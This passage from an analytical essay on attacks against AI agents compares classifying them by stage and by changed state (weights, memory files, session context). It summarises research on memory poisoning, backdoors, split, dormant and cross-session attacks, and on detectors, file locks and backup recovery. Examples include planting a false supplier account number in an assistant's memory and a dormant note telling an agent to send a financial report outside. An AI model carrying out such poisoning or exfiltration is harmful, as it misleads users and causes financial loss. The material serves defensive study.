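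This affects how long the change survives. The formula treats days until removal as a separate input, but people usually remove a change because they have noticed its effects. With the values in the table, the index produces ten wrong answers a day, the backdoor one every two days and the memory one every five. If one wrong answer in 20 led somebody to find and remove the cause, each change would affect 20 interactions on average before its removal. That would take two days for the index, 40 for the backdoor and 100 for the memory.

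In this version, the states differ in how long the change lasts but not in how many interactions it affects. A real difference in exposure would come from how easily people can recognise a wrong answer and trace it to its cause. An employee can compare a cited wiki page with an invoice, but can't check a model's weights that way.

Whether users notice also depends on the attack. In the Sleeper Attack runs with planted instructions, agents completed everything the user had asked for in 77.9% of cases, so in many successful attacks the user would have had no failed task to investigate. The figure for corrupted facts was lower, at 29.1%, largely because an agent that uses the wrong value has by definition not done the task. But the user may not notice the failure at once, since a payment to the wrong account, for example, looks finished until the supplier complains.

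The formula also treats the number of users as fixed, which is wrong if the change spreads through files. It counts only the original change, but if the agent has written further entries based on that change, the effects continue after the original is removed. Above all, the formula gives every affected interaction the same weight.

### How much harm each affected interaction does

Suppose the employee whose memory contains the false number works in accounts payable, and half of the affected answers lead to a payment of €30,000. The expected loss is 18 × 0.5 × €30,000, or €270,000. People who consult the wiki page are mostly checking something else, so suppose only 1% of its wrong answers lead to such a payment. The expected loss is then 140 × 0.01 × €30,000, or €42,000. This is less than a sixth of the loss from the private memory, although the wiki page affects about eight times as many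 interactions.

An attack success rate doesn't show such a difference, because it counts a success once whatever follows. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* proposes a measure called counterfactual memory regret. The researchers give an agent the same later tasks twice, once with a clean memory and once with an altered one, and compare the results. Each task has a list of requirements, and the loss is the share that the agent fails to meet:

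L = 1 − (requirements met ÷ requirements)

Regret is the expected difference between the two runs:

regret = E[L with altered memory − L with clean memory]

A regret of 0.10 means that the attack raises the failure rate by ten percentage points on tasks that the agent either passes or fails. On tasks with several requirements, it means that the share of requirements the agent misses rises by an average of ten percentage points. Regret is measured against a clean run, so it excludes errors that the agent would have made without the attack.

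Researchers used different criteria to choose from a fixed set of plausible edits to an agent's memory. Choosing the edits with the best success rate raised attack success by 17.8 percentage points over a random choice, but raised the loss by only 0.013. Choosing by severity raised the loss by 0.100 while success remained high. Over 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks, these increases in loss would mean 13 and 100 additional failures, respectively.

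An attack can succeed on some tasks and still improve the agent's overall performance. The success rate in this study counts tasks that an agent completes with a clean memory and fails with an altered one. It leaves out tasks that change from failure to success, so it doesn't measure the attack's total effect. One earlier attack, DrunkAgent, succeeded in 10.6% of cases on a set of office-type tasks with GPT-4o, yet its regret was −0.136, with a margin of error of 0.104, which means the agent did better overall with the poisoned memory than with the clean one.

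The most harmful edits changed something that later decisions relied on. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service note requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $500, and the edit marks one recurring account as approved in advance. A false detail about the same customer's preferred greeting might be just as likely to survive in memory but would do almost no harm. Removing the altered detail from the memory reduced regret by 0.34, compared with 0.02 for removing an irrelevant one. The harm therefore came mainly from the altered detail, not from a general disturbance of the memory.

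Regret is already an average over all tasks, so it can replace the chance of effect in the exposure formula if the test tasks match what users ask for. A regret of 0.02 over the employee's 900 interactions would mean 18 additional failures.

The measure still doesn't capture damage in money or safety. A payment task might have three requirements: the right payee, the right amount and a confirmation to the supplier. A false account number breaks one of them, for a loss of about 0.33. If the task's only requirement were that the supplier receives the money, the loss would be 1. In both versions, an invoice for €100 counts the same as one for €1 million. The measure also tracks only one agent's memory, so it has to be combined with the number of users to describe an attack on a shared store.

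MemHarm, the method that searches for the worst edit, also assumes that the attacker can test edits on resettable copies of the agent and measure the loss each time. That is realistic for open-source agents but less so for a company's private assistant, whose later tasks an outsider can only guess. The results show how much harm a small edit can do, but they don't measure how often attackers will find such an edit.

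### What severity scores count

Security teams often rank weaknesses with a general scoring system before deciding what to repair. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested four such systems on 56 attacks against language models, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. The systems were the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC, which helps organisations decide how urgently to act. The scores varied little between attacks, so an attack that ends with the session could be rated about as serious as a backdoor in a model's weights.

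Part of that uniformity may come from the method. Three language models did the scoring, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged and rounded the scores before reviewing them. Averaging pulls extreme scores toward the middle. The study is from 2024, before most of the work on agent memory. Its seven types describe techniques, so it never compared one technique across several states.

A deeper reason may be that neither scoring system has a field for how long a change lasts, and only DREAD has one for how many users are affected. The CVSS version 3 ratings that the study prints cover how an attacker gets access, how difficult the attack is, what privileges and user actions it needs, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. They also include scope, which records whether the damage crosses from the vulnerable component into another. Scope is the closest of these fields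 to spread, but it is a yes-or-no answer. DREAD covers reach better because affected users are one of its five factors.

Two comparisons from the supplier example can test whether any scoring system, including one written for AI, accounts for durability and blast radius. The system should score a false number in an email that the assistant reads once differently from the same number saved in the assistant's memory for the same employee, because the memory entry lasts longer. It should also score that memory entry differently from a wiki page containing the number, because the entry reaches one employee and 2,000 people use the page.

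A single score for all of a software vendor's customers would fail both tests, because each customer's setup often determines whether an assistant saves what it reads and who shares the saved content. The vendor can rate how easily an attacker gets content saved and how readily the model acts on it. The company that runs the assistant has to supply the number of users affected, how long the change lasts and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

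## Does the state changed tell a defender more than the stage?

Defenders try to prevent malicious changes, detect the changes or their effects, and recover by returning the system to a condition they can trust. We can compare how well stage and state guide these tasks by holding one constant and varying the other.

In one pair of attacks on the company's assistant, both attackers change the weights. One puts the false account number for the supplier into the fine-tuning data, and the other alters the finished model's weights on the server that runs it. In another pair, both attackers email the assistant after deployment. The first email affects only the session in which the assistant reads it, while the second leads the assistant to save the false number in memory.

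These pairs are arguments rather than experimental evidence, and none of the studies below compared defenders who knew only the stage of an attack with defenders who knew only the state it changed.

### Prevention: who had access, and what they could write

The stage is more useful for preventing attacks on the weights. To keep the false number out of the fine-tuning data, the company has to control who supplies records and check the records before training. To protect the weights on the server, it has to restrict who can write to the model file and guard the machine's memory against faults. Neither measure stops the other attack, and the company can't work out which measure it needs just from knowing that both attacks change the weights.

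For the two emails, a defender can choose the first defences from the stage alone. A mail filter, or a rule that the assistant should distrust instructions in email, applies to both attacks. A defender who also knows which state each attack changes can add a check when the assistant tries to save something. That check can't stop the injection that lasts one session, because the assistant never saves it.

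Stage also helps show who could have made a change, and so who is responsible for repairing it. Chu sorts attacks by component, and so needs a separate table to list the possible actors: developers, operators, users, other agents, component suppliers, and the environment, which includes the web pages and documents that an agent processes. An untrustworthy developer might poison the training data, while an untrustworthy operator might connect the agent to a dangerous tool. The table links memory only to the environment, although the attacker in the patient-record experiments by Sunil and colleagues was an ordinary user.

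Some checks are possible only before release. A company can compare a downloaded model with the hash its supplier published, or reject any component missing from an approved list. Chu proposes a standard list of this kind, an "agent bill of materials", but notes that outsiders can't obtain hashes for the weights of closed models. A release check can't find a false entry in the memory an assistant keeps for an employee, because that memory is empty until the employee starts using the assistant.

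A label that implies the wrong stage can lead a defender to put a check in the wrong place. Chu gives the example of a poisoned retrieval store, for which the closest category he found in a list of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, was training data poisoning. The usual remedy is to validate data when the developer first loads it, which misses entries added while the system is running. Chu chose the category partly through his own interpretation, so a more careful analyst might have avoided the mistake without classifying attacks by state.

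### Locking the files

An operator could try to prevent memory attacks by making the memory read-only. Chen and colleagues tested this on an agent that keeps its memory, instructions and configuration in files. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent's decisions, so a malicious write comes from the same program as a legitimate one and has the same permissions.

They tested five controls on the memory file against six ways of changing it: overwriting it, adding to it, cutting it short, replacing it with another file, deleting it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it. Marking the file read-only stopped only the first three. Giving the system administrator ownership of the file also stopped the agent from restoring write permission, but the agent could still replace or delete the file because it controlled the folder.

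Three stronger controls blocked all six. One was a setting that makes a file unchangeable, and the others were AppArmor and Landlock, two Linux features that restrict what a program may do. But these controls also rejected an update the operator had approved.

Chen and colleagues describe the underlying problem with a simple condition:

π(a) = π(ℓ)

Here a is a malicious operation, ℓ is a legitimate one, and π(x) is everything a control can observe about operation x, such as the program, the file and the type of change. When π(a) = π(ℓ), the control has to allow both operations or block both. Neither the stage nor the state helps to separate them, since both operations happen during deployment and change the same file.

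A better control therefore needs more information. Chen and colleagues suggest a trusted program that approves updates, fixed periods in which updates are allowed, or separate permissions for different kinds of file. Separate permissions would use a finer classification of state. An agent may need to update its memory every day but its standing instructions only when the operator approves, so locking the instructions would block fewer legitimate updates than locking the memory. Chen and colleagues ran the blocking tests only on the memory file, so this advantage is untested.

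### Checking the content before saving it

A program that reads the content of a proposed memory has more to go on than one that observes only file operations. *MemPoison* tests such checks on 1,227 cases with ten language models and three memory designs. It distinguishes three kinds of attack, which the supplier example can illustrate:

- Direct: one note gives the false account number.
- Split: one note says that the supplier has two accounts, another that it prefers the newer one, and a third gives the newer account's number.
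- Dormant: a note tells the assistant to use a different account, but only when it prepares the end-of-month payments.

The table gives the share of tests in which the agent's answer matched the attacker's aim.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
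| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check prevented about nine in ten of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and more than half of the split and dormant ones.

*MemPoison* describes the weakness as structural, because the harm appears only after each record has passed the check. This explanation fits split attacks well but dormant attacks less well. The benchmark's example of a dormant attack is a note with instructions for the agent to copy a financial report to an outside address. A careful reader could object to that note before the agent saved it, because a dormant memory is readable, unlike a dormant backdoor.

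The defence at retrieval had almost the opposite strengths. Favouring reliable sources hardly affected direct attacks but prevented about two thirds of split ones. Split attacks usually need several fragments to reach the context together, and when the system retrieved all of them, they caused the harmful answer 83.6% of the time. Checks at writing and at retrieval therefore protect the same store against different attacks, so defenders need to know more than which store an attack changes.

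The combined defences lowered the agents' accuracy on harmless tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%. But the harmless runs just left out the malicious memory, so they didn't test honest updates that look like attacks, such as a note that a supplier really has changed banks. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that telling such updates from real attacks is the difficult part of protecting a memory store.

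Li and colleagues' Sleeper Attack benchmark runs the same attack strategies through session context, memory and skill files. They compared three defences on 450 cases for each of four models. The simplest adds warnings about unreliable content to the agent's instructions. Another uses LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to mark unsafe tool results as untrusted. The third uses a small monitoring model to examine tool results and block unsafe writes to memory or skill files.

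| Defence | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 14.7% | 31.8% |
| Warnings | 18.0% | 20.2% | 34.2% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 22.0% | 16.9% | 30.7% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Monitor with write checks | 16.9% | 15.1% | 22.2% | 11.3% | 16.4% |

Even the best defence left about half of the successful attacks in place. On average, it beat LlamaGuard by only 3.4 percentage points. That lead may come from its write checks, which act where content enters persistent state, or from its use of a different model to judge the content. The averages also combine all three kinds of state, although a write check can't protect session context. Warnings more than halved the attack rate on DeepSeek-R1 but did little on Qwen3.5-Plus, so a defender has to test a defence on the model in use even when both stage and state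 are known.

### Detection: can a check on one layer reveal a change in another?

An investigator trying to detect a change in the weights benefits from knowing both the state and the stage. Because the changed state is the weights, the investigator needs to test the model itself, and reading memories and documents won't help. The stage determines whether comparing copies of the weights could work. If the company computed a signature of the weights when it released the model, weights altered later on the server will no longer match it. But if the model learned the false number during fine-tuning, its weights will still match, because the company computed the signature after the damage.

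For the two emails, the state changed is a better guide for a defender than the stage. Once the session closes, the first injection remains only in the mailbox and any logs the company keeps. The second has left an entry in the employee's saved memory, where someone can find it.

Chu offers a general argument that a defender has to look in the right place. He calls a defence pure if its alerts depend only on the content of one layer of the agent. He calls an attack localised if its payload appears only in one layer and leaves the content of every other layer statistically unchanged. If d is a pure defence in one layer and a is an attack localised in another, then

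Pr[d alerts | a] = Pr[d alerts | no attack]

The proof takes one step. The defence's alerts depend entirely on content that the attack has not changed, so the defence is exactly as likely to raise an alert during the attack as without it. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the layers share no observable content, so the proposition is useful only to the extent that this assumption is realistic.

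A poisoned memory is confined to the memory layer only until the system retrieves it. While the supplier's false account number stays in the store, a filter on the assistant's context receives the same text as it would without the attack. When an employee asks about the supplier, the system copies the entry into the context, where the filter can read it. If the assistant then makes the payment, a check on its tool calls also receives the false number.

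The same reasoning applies to a backdoor. Chu is right that an audit of an agent's memory can't find a dormant payload in the weights. But once a trigger makes the agent upload a file, a program that monitors tool calls can observe the upload. Attacks that do harm through the model's answers or actions have to change them, which gives defences in other layers something to detect.

Some attacks do harm without passing through the model. In the Postmark incident, a tampered server added a hidden recipient after the agent asked it to send an ordinary email. A filter that examined only the agent's context would have missed the attack. Chu's proposition describes this case well.

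A text filter can't examine embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search component compares, and Chu might reply that his memory layer consists of these. But a retrieval system normally also keeps the matching text and gives it to the model, so a filter could examine that text. Chu also excludes from his proposition defences that examine several layers and attacks whose payload spans several layers. This is a large exclusion, because he says elsewhere that dangerous attacks frequently involve several layers at once.

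He found no published defence for seven combinations of layer and delay, and he also treats these as practical instances of the proposition. But a lack of published defences doesn't show that a defence in another layer would fail.

Even when a filter can read the malicious text, it may not recognise it. When stored content reappeared in a later session, the filters that Xie and colleagues tested missed most of the attacks. Knowing the state is still more useful than knowing the stage for finding changes before they do harm, because a defender can then inspect the kind of state that might contain them.

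### False alarms when an agent updates itself

Inspecting the right files doesn't tell a defender whether a change is malicious. Chen and colleagues ran several detectors on 55 attacks and 60 ordinary runs. The ordinary runs covered programming, research, system administration and general assistance.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks detected | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Files before and after a run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
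| Falco | System activity that matches set rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Size and timing, adjusted to the type of work | Individual writes | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Individual writes | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged all 32 ordinary runs in which the agent changed its own files, so in effect it detected updates rather than attacks. STIDE detected every attack but also flagged nearly every ordinary run, including 26 of the 28 in which the agent changed none of its own files.

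The last two detectors raised fewer false alarms but could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks, because they need an identifiable write to one of the agent's files and a valid measure of its size. The size-and-timing detector gives each write a score:

score = max(|s − μₛ| / σₛ, |t − μₜ| / σₜ)

Here s is the change in the file's size, and t is the logarithm of the time since the last write of the same kind to that file. μ and σ are the average and the spread of each quantity in ordinary use. The detector flags a write that scores 2 or more. An attacker who changes one digit of an account number leaves the file's size unchanged. If ordinary edits to that file are also small, only the timing could reveal the attack.

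Even a moderate rate of false alarms is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack. At the rates in the table, AIDE would flag about 530 of the 999 runs without one. The decision tree would flag about 50, but it detected only 15 of the 55 attacks. These rates are rough, because the 60 ordinary runs repeated 20 scenarios three times each, and Chen and colleagues did not choose the four kinds of work to represent typical users.

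They also tested provenance tracking, which records where a change came from. In 21 attacks and 21 matching harmless runs, the records always showed which file had changed and that the agent had written to it. In 13 of the attacks, the malicious content came from a file. The records linked that source file to the write in 12 of these attacks, and linked the corresponding file to the write in all 13 matching harmless runs. Provenance therefore showed which program changed what, but didn't distinguish malicious changes from harmless ones.

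### Attacks divided between sessions

Attackers can also split an attack across sessions so that each one looks harmless. One session might list a company's files, another read a configuration file, a third summarise the passwords in it, and a fourth send the summary to an outside address as a "report".

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduced CSTM-Bench to test detectors for such attacks. The benchmark covers 26 kinds of attack. Each scenario comes with one of seven written policies, such as the rules for a customer-support agent, which defines what counts as a violation. There are two sets of 54 scenarios. One set hides the signs of an attack among other messages. For the other, a program reworded the messages to look innocent, which produced 12 scenarios where no single session reveals the attack.

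Azarafrooz compared three designs built on the same language model. The first judges each session separately. The second gives the model a full log of the messages from every session. The third keeps a list of up to 50 of the most suspicious fragments and shows the model only those.

Recall, the share of attacks detected, fell by about half for the first two designs between the first set and the second. The full log fitted easily within the model's context window, so having all the evidence was not enough. The short list, which is Azarafrooz's own proposal, had the highest recall on both sets and was the only design whose recall held up. Azarafrooz tested only Claude models in a small study and did not try to improve the prompts, and so presents the results as a comparison of designs, not a ranking of products.

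The benchmark also combines detection and running cost in one score:

CSTM = 0.7 × F₁ + 0.3 × stability

F₁ is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and R is recall, the share of attacks detected before the harmful action. Stability measures how well the list keeps its order from one scan to the next, which lets the server reuse earlier calculations. A detector that needs less computation can therefore outscore one that finds more attacks, so a defender should check the separate figures.

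All these attacks happen during deployment, so the stage doesn't distinguish them from ordinary prompt injection. The state can help, because the pieces of an attack may build up in a memory, a shared file or a database. But in what Azarafrooz calls a mosaic attack, someone asks hundreds of harmless questions and combines the answers into, for example, a map of the company's internal systems. Only the attacker's own notes change, so a defender who looked for altered state would find none and would instead need to know that the questions were related.

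Azarafrooz argues that detectors should examine incoming messages instead of logs of what the agent did. The argument treats the attacker's goal G, the messages M, the agent's actions E and the logs L as a chain, G → M → E → L, in which information can only be lost at each step:

I(G; M) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

I(G; M) is the mutual information between the goal and the messages, or how much the messages reduce uncertainty about the goal. The inequality holds if the goal influences the agent only through the messages. A backdoor in the weights violates this condition. An honest user's message may trigger the backdoor and reveal almost nothing about the attacker, while the log shows a file going to the attacker's server. So whether the messages or the log is more informative depends on which state the attacker changed.

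### Recovery: what to restore, and from when

Recovery depends mainly on which state the attack changed. After either attack on the weights, the company needs clean weights. Knowing the stage helps it decide which copy to restore. It can restore the released model if someone tampered with the weights on the server, but it needs a version from before the fine-tuning if the fine-tuning was poisoned.

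The two emails arrived at the same stage but need different repairs. Closing the session ends the first email's effect on the assistant, but the second leaves a memory entry that the company must correct. In both cases, the company also has to deal with any payment the assistant has already made.

Chen and colleagues tested whether backups could repair an agent's files. Restoring the files worked after attacks that only corrupted them, whether or not the agent could reach the backups. If an attack was also meant to destroy the backups, only those outside the agent's control survived. In a further test, protected backups restored the files exactly after all eight attacks, and the agent worked normally again.

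The researchers already knew which backup was clean, but a company usually won't. Suppose the false account number enters the assistant's memory for an employee on Monday and somebody notices on Friday. Every backup from Monday night onward contains the false number, while Sunday's lacks everything the assistant has legitimately learned since. Someone who doesn't know the attack happened on Monday may restore a copy that still contains the false number, or go back further than necessary. Backup software can confirm that a restored file matches the saved one, but it can't check whether the contents are true.

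Going back to an earlier state loses more files in some kinds of work than in others. In 236 ordinary runs, the median session changed one of the agent's files, and the averages for the four kinds of work ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files. Chen and colleagues warn against multiplying these figures to estimate a week's loss, because several changes to the same file count as one lost file.

Removing only the malicious entries avoids most of that loss. *MemPoison* took the malicious entries out of the retrieved text and generated each harmful answer again. The new answer was clean in 95.7% of cases for direct attacks, 88.9% for split attacks and 92.2% for dormant ones. This is good evidence that deletion works when a defender knows which entries to delete. The defender has to find every fragment of a split attack and, if the attack is older, any later entries that the agent based on the original.

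Provenance is more useful here than it was for detection. Once someone has identified a false entry, a record of when the agent wrote it can help the company choose a backup and find other entries from the same source. But in eight of the 21 attacks that Chen and colleagues traced, the content came from a user's message or the network, so the operating system had no source file to record. The agent's software would have to record where the content came from, as it would under the source labels that Maloyan and Namiot propose.

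The link can also break when an agent rewrites information. In Azarafrooz's example, an agent summarises a secret in a weekly digest and later sends it out with a status report, with nothing to show that the text came from a protected source. Chu proposes, but has not tested, a log that would record which memories and tool results the agent used at each step, who authorised the action and whether anyone could reverse it. An investigator could use the log to trace a wrong payment to the memory behind it, and then to the session that created that memory.

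The table shows what supports each defence, by the kind of state that the attack changed.

| State | Prevention | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | **Argument:** check training data and restrict access to model files | **Argument:** signatures reveal later edits but not earlier poisoning. **Experiment:** ordinary tests missed backdoors with rare triggers | **Argument:** restore a clean copy. **Experiment:** unlearning suppressed many test backdoors |
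| Persistent stores | **Experiment:** strong file locks blocked every tested change, but also an approved update; checks at writing stopped most direct attacks and fewer split or dormant ones | **Experiment:** detectors that covered most attacks also flagged many ordinary runs | **Experiment:** protected backups restored files, and removing known entries corrected most answers. **Argument:** better logs would help to choose a backup |
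| Ephemeral context | **Experiment:** the best of three defences roughly halved attack success, averaged over session context, memory and skill files | **Experiment:** judging sessions separately missed many attacks divided between them | **Argument:** close the session and reverse its actions where possible |
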